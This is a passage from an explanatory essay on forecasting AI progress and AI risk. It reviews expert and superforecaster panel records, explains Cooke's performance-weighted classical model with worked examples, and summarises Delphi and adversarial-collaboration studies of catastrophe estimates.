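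Neither discipline had an advantage. Both overestimated how much AI would help a skilled person at work, whereas people had underestimated how well it would do on tests. METR's experiment was small, though, and its result soon went out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, programmers from the original study were about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, although neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Many programmers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the largest gains. The experts may have been right that AI would make programmers faster, but expected it too soon.

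In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a much larger comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects new forecasts every month for three years. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. About a quarter of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

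In the first three rounds, experts from different disciplines made similar forecasts. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question about the pace of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This goes against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and that people in the industry are excitable. Experts disagreed widely within each group, and their field didn't explain the disagreement. But with that much disagreement and only about 70 people in most groups, the comparisons could easily miss moderate differences between fields. The later survey of economists did find one, in forecasts of growth after rapid AI progress.

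Superforecasters were close to the experts too. The two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the questions about AI progress, and where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%.

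The institute had to correct the wording of one widely noticed result in its report. Its launch announcement said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in December 2030 as the best match to reality. The 23% is therefore a forecast of how the panel will vote. Critics pointed out that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The figure might be close to the experts' probability of rapid progress if they assumed that everyone would agree in 2030 about what had happened, but nobody can tell from the answers.

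By spring 2026 the panel expected more from AI than it had the previous summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, while 11% moved down by more than one level.

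Forecast revisions don't show who was right. The institute said at the launch that it would compare expert groups' accuracy as questions resolved, but no ranking of the disciplines seems to have appeared yet. The closest thing to one is METR's experiment, in which the two disciplines' forecasts were both wrong and differed by one percentage point.

### Mathematics and other forecasts that were too low

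Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

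Hardly anyone had expected this so soon:

| Who | When asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind around 2054 (median) |
| Experts on the panel | 2025 | 60% chance that AI substantially helps to solve one by 2040 (median) |
| Leading forecasters, human and AI | Summer 2026 | 5% chance that AI solves one in 2026 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis is settled around 2035 |

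The first figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the third from Alexander (2026), *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and the last from Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz notes that the Metaculus date was in the 2040s as recently as July, and that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date.

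These forecasts were better than they look, because a median date of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026. If the researchers thought a solution was equally likely in every year, their median implies a chance of about 5% by the end of 2026, and the panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 8%. But most people who answer 2054 presumably put less than an equal share of the probability on the first two years, so they would have given a lower figure if asked directly.

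The same arithmetic can help compare forecasters within the panel. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, which implies about 14% or more by the end of 2026. The most pessimistic quarter gave at most 30%, which implies about 3% or less. The solutions were therefore at least four times as likely under the optimists' forecasts as under the pessimists'. This is useful evidence, but it is again about mathematics and may again reflect a single underlying trend.

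Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, lists other forecasts that were too low, including some of his own. The table adds two of the panel's median forecasts and the one subject on Todd's list where most people were right:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Panel experts: 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
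| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Panel experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

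The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the programming result. The result is less dramatic than it looks, because the model scored 33% by solving five of only 15 problems.

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What company heads predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. The scenario *AI 2027* has also done well, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. Todd chose the items on this list to support an argument, and several of them measure the same trend. Still, a forecaster with no consistent bias would also have made some large overestimates, and those are hard to find in forecasts of test scores.

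Todd says he erred because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He put many of his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older one. This hedge was reasonable and would have looked wise if progress had slowed again. Forecasters who hedge against the same uncertainty will all be wrong in the same direction on every question it affects, so many errors may come from one reasonable decision.

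Good test scores can also lead people to overestimate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) takes forecasts of how long a task AI can complete and compares them with data on real research work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from tests gave a figure 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, which did best on Todd's list, gave a figure more than 100 times too long for both companies. Test problems come with clear instructions and a definite answer, which research at a company often lacks. METR's earlier experiment with programmers found a similar gap.

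### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, as of July 2026, several systems in a running competition were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the competition uses questions generated from data, such as whether a share price will rise, and half uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

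The comparison has a weakness, which is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to estimate how they would do on the newer questions. A contest run by Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to be significant. A year earlier the professionals had won by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten still beat every AI system. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks that they are close. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

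AI forecasting systems are less reliable at conditional forecasts, which every method of splitting an AI risk estimate into parts needs. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago, Alexander says, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers there think the systems have improved since but are still behind the best superforecasters. A reader who asks an AI system "if governments fail to act, how likely is a catastrophe?" should therefore trust the answer less than the system's overall score suggests.

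The systems also underestimate AI. They shared in the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. Shortly before the Riemann proof became public, someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within about 40 days. It answered 0.05% and said anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its main mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed. People don't do this well either. In the week after the announcement, the market price for P versus NP, another famous problem, being solved before 2028 rose from 5 cents to more than 50, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

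When superforecasters and AI systems agree that progress will be slow, their agreement is weak evidence because both rely heavily on past frequencies, and the AI systems learned partly from what human forecasters wrote.

### Forecasts about society

Nearly all of this evidence is about what AI can do. Far fewer forecasts about how economies and governments respond have resolved, and those show a different pattern. On Todd's list, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and, slightly, the use of AI at work, but most were right that GDP and employment would hardly change. Doubling every forecast to correct for the underestimates of AI's test scores would have made the GDP forecasts worse.

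Political forecasts may be harder still. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that write out their reasoning, AI agents and the size of the largest training runs. But AI propaganda surged less than he predicted, and the internet didn't split into separate ideological networks. *AI 2027* similarly had China merging its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. One forecaster's record can't show that politics is harder for everyone, and Kokotajlo's political predictions may have been more daring than his technical ones. Still, his record is a reason not to trust people on politics just because they were right about technology.

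Superforecasters' views on AI risk still deserve weight even though they were wrong about technology, because their conditional forecasts limit how much that error can matter. Even assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 was only 1%. A reader who thinks superforecasters badly underestimate AI progress should therefore raise the group's estimate towards 1%. Going above 1% requires a reason to think they are also wrong about what people and institutions would do with such systems, or about how dangerous the systems would be. No resolved question has tested their judgement on either point.

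Mara and Jonas are in the same position. The record gives them some reason to expect dangerous systems sooner than superforecasters do, and so to expect governments to have less time, but it contains almost nothing on how governments would use that time. Most of the panel's social questions won't resolve before 2030. One of them, on white-collar employment in the United States, will test the experts' forecasts against those of AI company heads. The median expert expected this employment to grow by 2% by 2030, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

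A few forecasts can be checked sooner. Economists estimated the chances that six American policies would pass by the end of 2026, and their median estimate was 15% or less for each. If none passes, their forecasts will look accurate, but so will those of anyone else who expected governments to do nothing.

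## Weighting experts by measured performance

Choosing among those economists requires questions that separate people who understand policy from people who simply expect little to happen. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology, developed a method called performance weighting that uses such questions. Experts estimate the quantities that a decision depends on, and they also answer seed questions, whose answers they don't know but the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts who are more accurate on the seed questions have more influence on the final estimate. The usual alternative, equal weighting, gives every expert the same influence.

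Researchers call Cooke's version the classical model, by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Scientists relied on it during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and other panels have applied it to nuclear safety, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. It could help even in a field whose average record is poor, because a few of its members may still forecast well. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so reputation won't identify those members.

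### How the classical model works

An expert answers each question with three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An economist who gives 1%, 2% and 4% for next year's growth thinks there is a 5% chance that growth will be below 1%, a 50% chance that it will be below 2% and a 95% chance that it will be below 4%. The three numbers mark off four intervals. Over many questions, the true values should fall into a well-calibrated expert's intervals in these proportions:

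p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The organisers count how many true values fell into each interval and divide by N, the number of seed questions. This gives the observed shares, s. Relative entropy measures how far s is from p:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I(s, p) is zero if the two match exactly and grows as they diverge. Even a well-calibrated expert's shares will differ from p by luck, so the organisers need to know how large a difference luck would produce. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are numerous and independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for comparing counts with expectations. The calibration score is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution is at least as large as the expert's. A score of 0.001 means that only one well-calibrated expert in a thousand would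 do this badly or worse by chance.

An expert could be well calibrated but too vague to be useful, like the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. The classical model therefore also rewards narrow estimates. For each question, the organisers take a range that covers every expert's percentiles (and the true value, on a seed question) and extend it by 10% at both ends. If rᵢ is the share of this range that lies in an expert's interval i, then:

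information = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

The information score is the average over all the questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives examples for a percentage that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, despite the wide range, because they put nearly half of the probability between 15 and 17.

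An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Some organisers choose whichever cutoff gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, while others set it low enough to keep everyone. The theory requires a cutoff above zero so that, in the long run, experts can't expect to gain weight by stating percentiles they don't believe.

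### An example with ten seed questions

Two invented experts, Vera and Paul, answer ten seed questions. The true values fall into Vera's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Paul gives narrower ranges, and his counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. For Vera:

I(s, p) = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444

| | Vera | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
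| I(s, p) | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| 2N × I(s, p) | 0.89 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration × information | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| **Weight** | **99.6%** | **0.4%** |

Paul's estimates are twice as informative, but this hardly helps him, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. With a calibration cutoff of 0.05, he would get no weight. Vera's calibration score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions. A score of 1 would require exactly 5% of the true values to fall in each outer interval, which takes at least 20 questions.

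### Do ten questions justify a weight of 99%?

Ten questions are enough to show that Paul is overconfident. The true value should fall outside a 90% range one time in ten, and Paul's fell outside six times. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts. But it doesn't follow that Vera's opinion is worth more than 200 times as much as Paul's. The calibration score drops steeply with each miss:

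| True values outside the 90% range | Counts | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 of 10 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 of 10 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 |
| 6 of 10 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 |

Luck can easily account for a difference of two misses. If two experts are equally overconfident and each misses 30% of the time, there is a 27% chance that one will miss at most two of the ten values and the other at least four. With the counts in the table, the luckier one would get about eight times the weight.

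Hanea and Nane add that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions. In one of their examples, two experts give identical answers except for four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. The expert who gets them right has a calibration score of 0.39, and the other has 0.83, because the model counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not ranking the experts who achieve it, but the model's weights are proportional to these scores. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

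A cautious organiser could use ten questions to remove experts like Paul and then weight the others almost equally. That would lose some information about who is best, but the answers to ten questions provide little of it.

### Does performance weighting beat a simple average?

Performance weights can't be fairly tested on the questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, therefore removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce at least nine wins 21% of the time.

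Cooke objected that this test is biased, and Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so both experts have done equally well and the combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one of the tails, the expert who expects heads does better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail we removed. The same thing happens whichever toss we remove, so the test makes performance weighting look worse than it is.

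In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split each of 13 studies in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of doing so well by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21 wins. The probability of at least 20 is 0.0047 if the comparisons are independent. They may not be, because the same experts answered both halves of each study.

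In 2014 Justin Eggstaff and colleagues split each study in every possible way. Colson and Cooke then corrected a few errors in Eggstaff's code and applied it to newer studies, focusing on splits that used four-fifths of the questions to set the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended that analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts.

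| Analysis | Comparisons | Wins for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Cooke | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 (73%) |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 (79%) |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 (86%) |

These results overlap because the last analysis includes most of the studies in the one before. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng also found a significant advantage in 28 older studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software. Cooke helped produce most of the favourable evidence, but the data are public, so anyone can check them.

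A more important reservation is that these later tests use the model's own measure of success, calibration multiplied by information. On calibration alone, equal weighting did slightly better on the held-out questions in the 49 studies, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weighting scored higher overall because its forecasts were narrower. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss of calibration is small, and for many decisions the extra precision is worth it. Someone planning for a catastrophe might still prefer a wider forecast that is more likely to include the true value.

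Even for someone who wants only a best guess, the gain from weighting is modest. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecast, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining those. Weighting by performance reduced the error by only about another 12%, apparently on the same questions used to set the weights.

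Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are consistently better or were just lucky. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members a thousand times, which keeps the answers but removes any consistent difference between people. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

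Real differences between experts don't guarantee stable weights, however. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. The researchers calculated the weights separately for every possible group of 13 of those questions. Only eight experts ever received weight, and seven of those eight had anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method but not any particular set of weights.

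### How much of this evidence is about society?

Most of the studies are about volcanoes, diseases, engineering and the environment. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, lists a few that are closer to the non-technical cruxes, including studies of geopolitics (9 experts and 16 seed questions), political violence (16 and 21) and food prices after Brexit (10 and 10).

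Performance weighting helps most when a panel includes at least one very well-calibrated expert. Where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted forecast scored 2.1 times as high as the equally weighted one on held-out questions, compared with only 1.2 times as high for the other panels. The political violence panel's best expert scored lower than the best experts on most other panels. This may be partly because the panel answered more seed questions than most, which makes errors easier to detect. It is also possible that nobody forecasts political violence well, in which case there is no good expert to give more weight to.

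### Contribution weights and small elite crowds

Cooke's weights depend on each expert's own answers, so two experts who copy each other both keep their full weight. In 2015 David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed measuring how much each person improves the group. They define a person's contribution as the difference between the group's average score with and without that person. They drop anyone whose contribution is negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

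In an invented example, A and B always agree, while C is bolder and slightly less accurate:

| Forecaster | Event that happens | Event that doesn't | Own Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0.160 | 0.001 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.160 | 0.001 |
| C | 95% | 60% | 0.181 | 0.011 |

The average of all three has a Brier score of 0.149. Without C it would be 0.160, and without A, 0.150. C is the worst individual forecaster but contributes by far the most, because A and B duplicate each other. Measuring contributions would be useful on AI risk, where many of the experts belong to one community. But contributions depend on who else is in the group and may be small, so measuring them takes many resolved questions.

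A simpler approach is to select the best people and ignore everyone else. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, studied 136 questions from the last season of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The elite forecasters had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. These are the crowds' average Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 2:

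| | Larger crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Forecasts by teams | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The elite crowds scored 20% to 23% better than the larger crowd, although they were less than a third of its size. Selecting forecasters mattered more than weighting them. The organisers' sophisticated formula gave the larger crowd's most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of a typical one, but a plain average of the elite teams' forecasts scored 15% better than that weighted forecast.

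Some of this advantage may come from experience, since 62% of the people in the larger crowds were new to the tournament, while the elite were veterans whom the organisers had invited to workshops. The method also needs a very large pool of forecasters. Thousands of people had forecast hundreds of questions before the elite crowds formed. The 2022 tournament on existential risk had only about thirty AI specialists, so the top 2% would be less than one person.

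The elite crowds were no better calibrated than the larger ones. They were better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, so the classical model might have chosen different people. Cooke illustrates the difference with two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days and spread their forecasts evenly from 5% to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never rains when it is below. The uncalibrated forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, but would get a terrible calibration score.

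Anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella should listen to the uncalibrated forecaster, because after a few weeks it becomes obvious that when that forecaster says 65%, it always rains. Nobody will be able to correct an estimate of AI risk this way, because the event can happen only once, so a person who needs that estimate has more reason to value calibration.

### Seed questions for an economic and an institutional crux

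The standard software for the classical model handles only quantities, whereas "would governments act in time?" has a yes-or-no answer. The model has a version for such questions, but it needs many more seed questions and few people have used it. Organisers can usually turn the question into a quantity. They might ask how many months would pass between a public warning and a binding rule. If an expert's percentiles are 6, 24 and 120 months, and the probability is spread evenly within each interval, the chance of a rule within 12 months is:

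0.05 + 0.45 × (12 − 6) / (24 − 6) = 20%

This doesn't work well if the rule may never come. In that case they could ask how many of 100 comparable warnings would lead to a binding rule within a year.

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the real subject and by whether the answer lies in the future. The best ask about future events in the same field. Questions about the past in a neighbouring field are a last resort. Here are some possibilities for two cruxes, how long firms take to reorganise around AI and how quickly governments respond to a danger:

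| Crux | Seed question | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | What share of American firms will report using AI in an official survey in June 2027? | Same field, future |
| Economic | What share of San Francisco's ride-hailing trips will self-driving cars provide in the second quarter of 2027? | Same field, future |
| Economic | In an unpublished survey, how many months did the typical hospital take to stop using paper records after buying an electronic system? | Neighbouring field, past |
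| Institutional | Of the AI bills introduced in American state legislatures in January 2027, what percentage will governors have signed by the end of July? | Same field, future |
| Institutional | How many serious AI incidents will companies report under New York's law in its first six months, if the state publishes the number? | Same field, future |
| Institutional | For car recalls in early 2027, how many days will typically have passed since the maker first learned of the defect? | Neighbouring field, future |

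Each crux would need about 15 such questions and preferably its own panel. The experts should answer in the same format as for the real questions. No question should test only memory. For example, asking how long American factories took to adopt electric motors would reward anyone who has read Paul David. Specialists can help write good questions, but they can't join the panel, because they would know the answers.

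The seed questions should also cover responses to shocks. If they were all about quantities that change slowly, they would reward experts who always expect things to stay the same, and the risk from AI depends heavily on what happens when things change. The organisers could therefore take half of the institutional questions from the months after accidents and scandals.

AI benchmarks would be easier to use, since new results arrive every month and everyone can check them. But predicting a score on a mathematics test takes knowledge of training methods and the test itself, not of how a legislature works or why a hospital keeps its paper records. Weighting experts by their benchmark predictions would have favoured people who expected fast AI progress and given them more say about governments. Daniel Kokotajlo's record is a warning against this, since his predictions have done better on technology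 than on politics.

Benchmarks also violate the model's assumption that the questions are independent. In the extreme case, ten scores all depend on one trend, so either all of them exceed an expert's 95th percentile or none does. A perfectly calibrated expert then has a 5% chance of missing all ten, which would produce a calibration score below one in a trillion because of one piece of bad luck. The economic and institutional questions could have the same problem if a recession or an election affected many of them at once.

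### Studies of AI risk so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that uses the classical model to weight experts on AI risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests panels of language models as a substitute for expert panels, describes performance weighting as part of standard practice in other high-stakes fields. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats calibration against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

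AI risk researchers have adopted other parts of structured elicitation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) both use the IDEA protocol, in which experts make estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise the estimates privately. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. They qualified with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions, neither of which measures accuracy.

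Seed questions might catch some of the experts' mistakes in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). One expert apparently ignored the baseline for a risk factor and gave a number three times lower. Another gave identical estimates whether the AI could do easy tasks or hard ones. The study checked whether experts who departed from the group's consensus also stated more uncertainty. But an expert who confidently and correctly disagreed with the group would do badly on that check, and only a known answer could show that the expert was right.

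The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may be the easiest place to start, since more of its questions resolve every year. Language models could answer thousands of seed questions cheaply, but their training data would contain many of the answers to questions about the past, so only questions about the future would test them fairly.

### Does accuracy carry over to unprecedented questions?

The method assumes that people who do well on seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. Researchers can rarely check this, because they consult experts when the true answer isn't available. The cross-validation studies use some seed questions to predict accuracy on others, usually from the same field and often from the same day. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if something particular to the seed questions caused the differences between experts, the results might not extend to other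 questions.

Forecasting accuracy carries over between similar questions. Atanasov and colleagues' elite forecasters stayed ahead on new questions in a new season. Those who had qualified for the elite group by trading in prediction markets later did as well at direct forecasting as those who had qualified by forecasting directly. But all the questions were about geopolitics, and half resolved within 82 days.

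Measured performance can carry over less well to a new kind of task than to a new subject. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Estimating AI risk by multiplying conditional probabilities requires judging dependence, but ordinary seed questions test only the ability to give ranges. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting by accuracy would hardly have changed the group's estimate.

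Seed questions are probably better for identifying overconfident experts than for identifying those whose central estimates are accurate. A person who gives ranges that are too narrow for car recalls and state laws is likely to do the same for AI treaties, since the error lies in how that person handles uncertainty. Knowing how many days a recall takes is less likely to help with a danger that has no precedent.

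One way to allow for this is to move the weights part of the way towards equality:

weight = t × (weight from seed questions) + (1 − t) × (equal weight)

Here t is the organiser's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how far accuracy carries over. If Vera gives governments a 90% chance of acting in time and Paul gives them 40%, the estimate is almost 90% under full performance weighting and 65% under equal weighting. If t is 0.3, it is 72%.

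Nobody has measured t for AI risk, but organisers could find out how quickly it falls as questions become less familiar. They could weight experts by their accuracy on questions about car recalls and test whether this improves forecasts of state AI laws, then of new international agreements, then of responses to the next serious AI incident. If the weighting no longer helped with international agreements, there would be little reason to expect it to help with responses to an incident.

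The value of t could also differ between links of the estimate. Legislatures have adopted thousands of rules, so an expert's good record of predicting how long that takes should count for a lot in estimating how long an AI law would take. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether a dangerous AI system would give any warning, so the weights on that question should stay close to equal. If Mara and Jonas both did well on the institutional seed questions but disagreed about the warning, performance weighting would do little to settle their disagreement.

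## Combining groups that still disagree

When seed questions can't show whose judgment to prefer, a decision-maker may be left with two groups of competent people who give very different answers. Several formulas can combine their estimates, but it makes sense to first resolve any disagreement that comes from misread questions or from facts that only one side knows.

### Estimate, exchange reasons, estimate again

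In the Delphi method, as in the IDEA protocol, experts make estimates, learn each other's reasons and then revise, but Delphi is anonymous and usually takes several rounds. Everyone makes the first estimate alone, so that nobody copies the most senior member of the group.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. In September 2025, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each AI risk they knew about. In October they saw histograms of the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could change their answers then and again in November. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts, and between 34 and 163 rated each risk.

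The experts' reasons are probably more useful than the histograms of their answers. An expert who sees only that most people said 5% may move towards 5% just to fit in, but if they also read that the others left out military systems, they can decide whether the question covers them. The study's survey also filled in people's earlier answers in later rounds, which saved time but made it easy to leave a number unchanged.

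On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if governments and companies took no new measures, and at 12% if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. These figures are much higher than most estimates in the 2022 tournament, but they are for a much milder event, since a catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

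According to the study, its figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts specialised in AI risk and had no record of accurate forecasts, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The estimates were within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is only weak support, since it would allow a true figure of 3% where the experts said 21.5%. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

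### What eight weeks of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project went much further than a Delphi survey. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which worried participants and sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

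| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement was partly a response to news. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments accurately.

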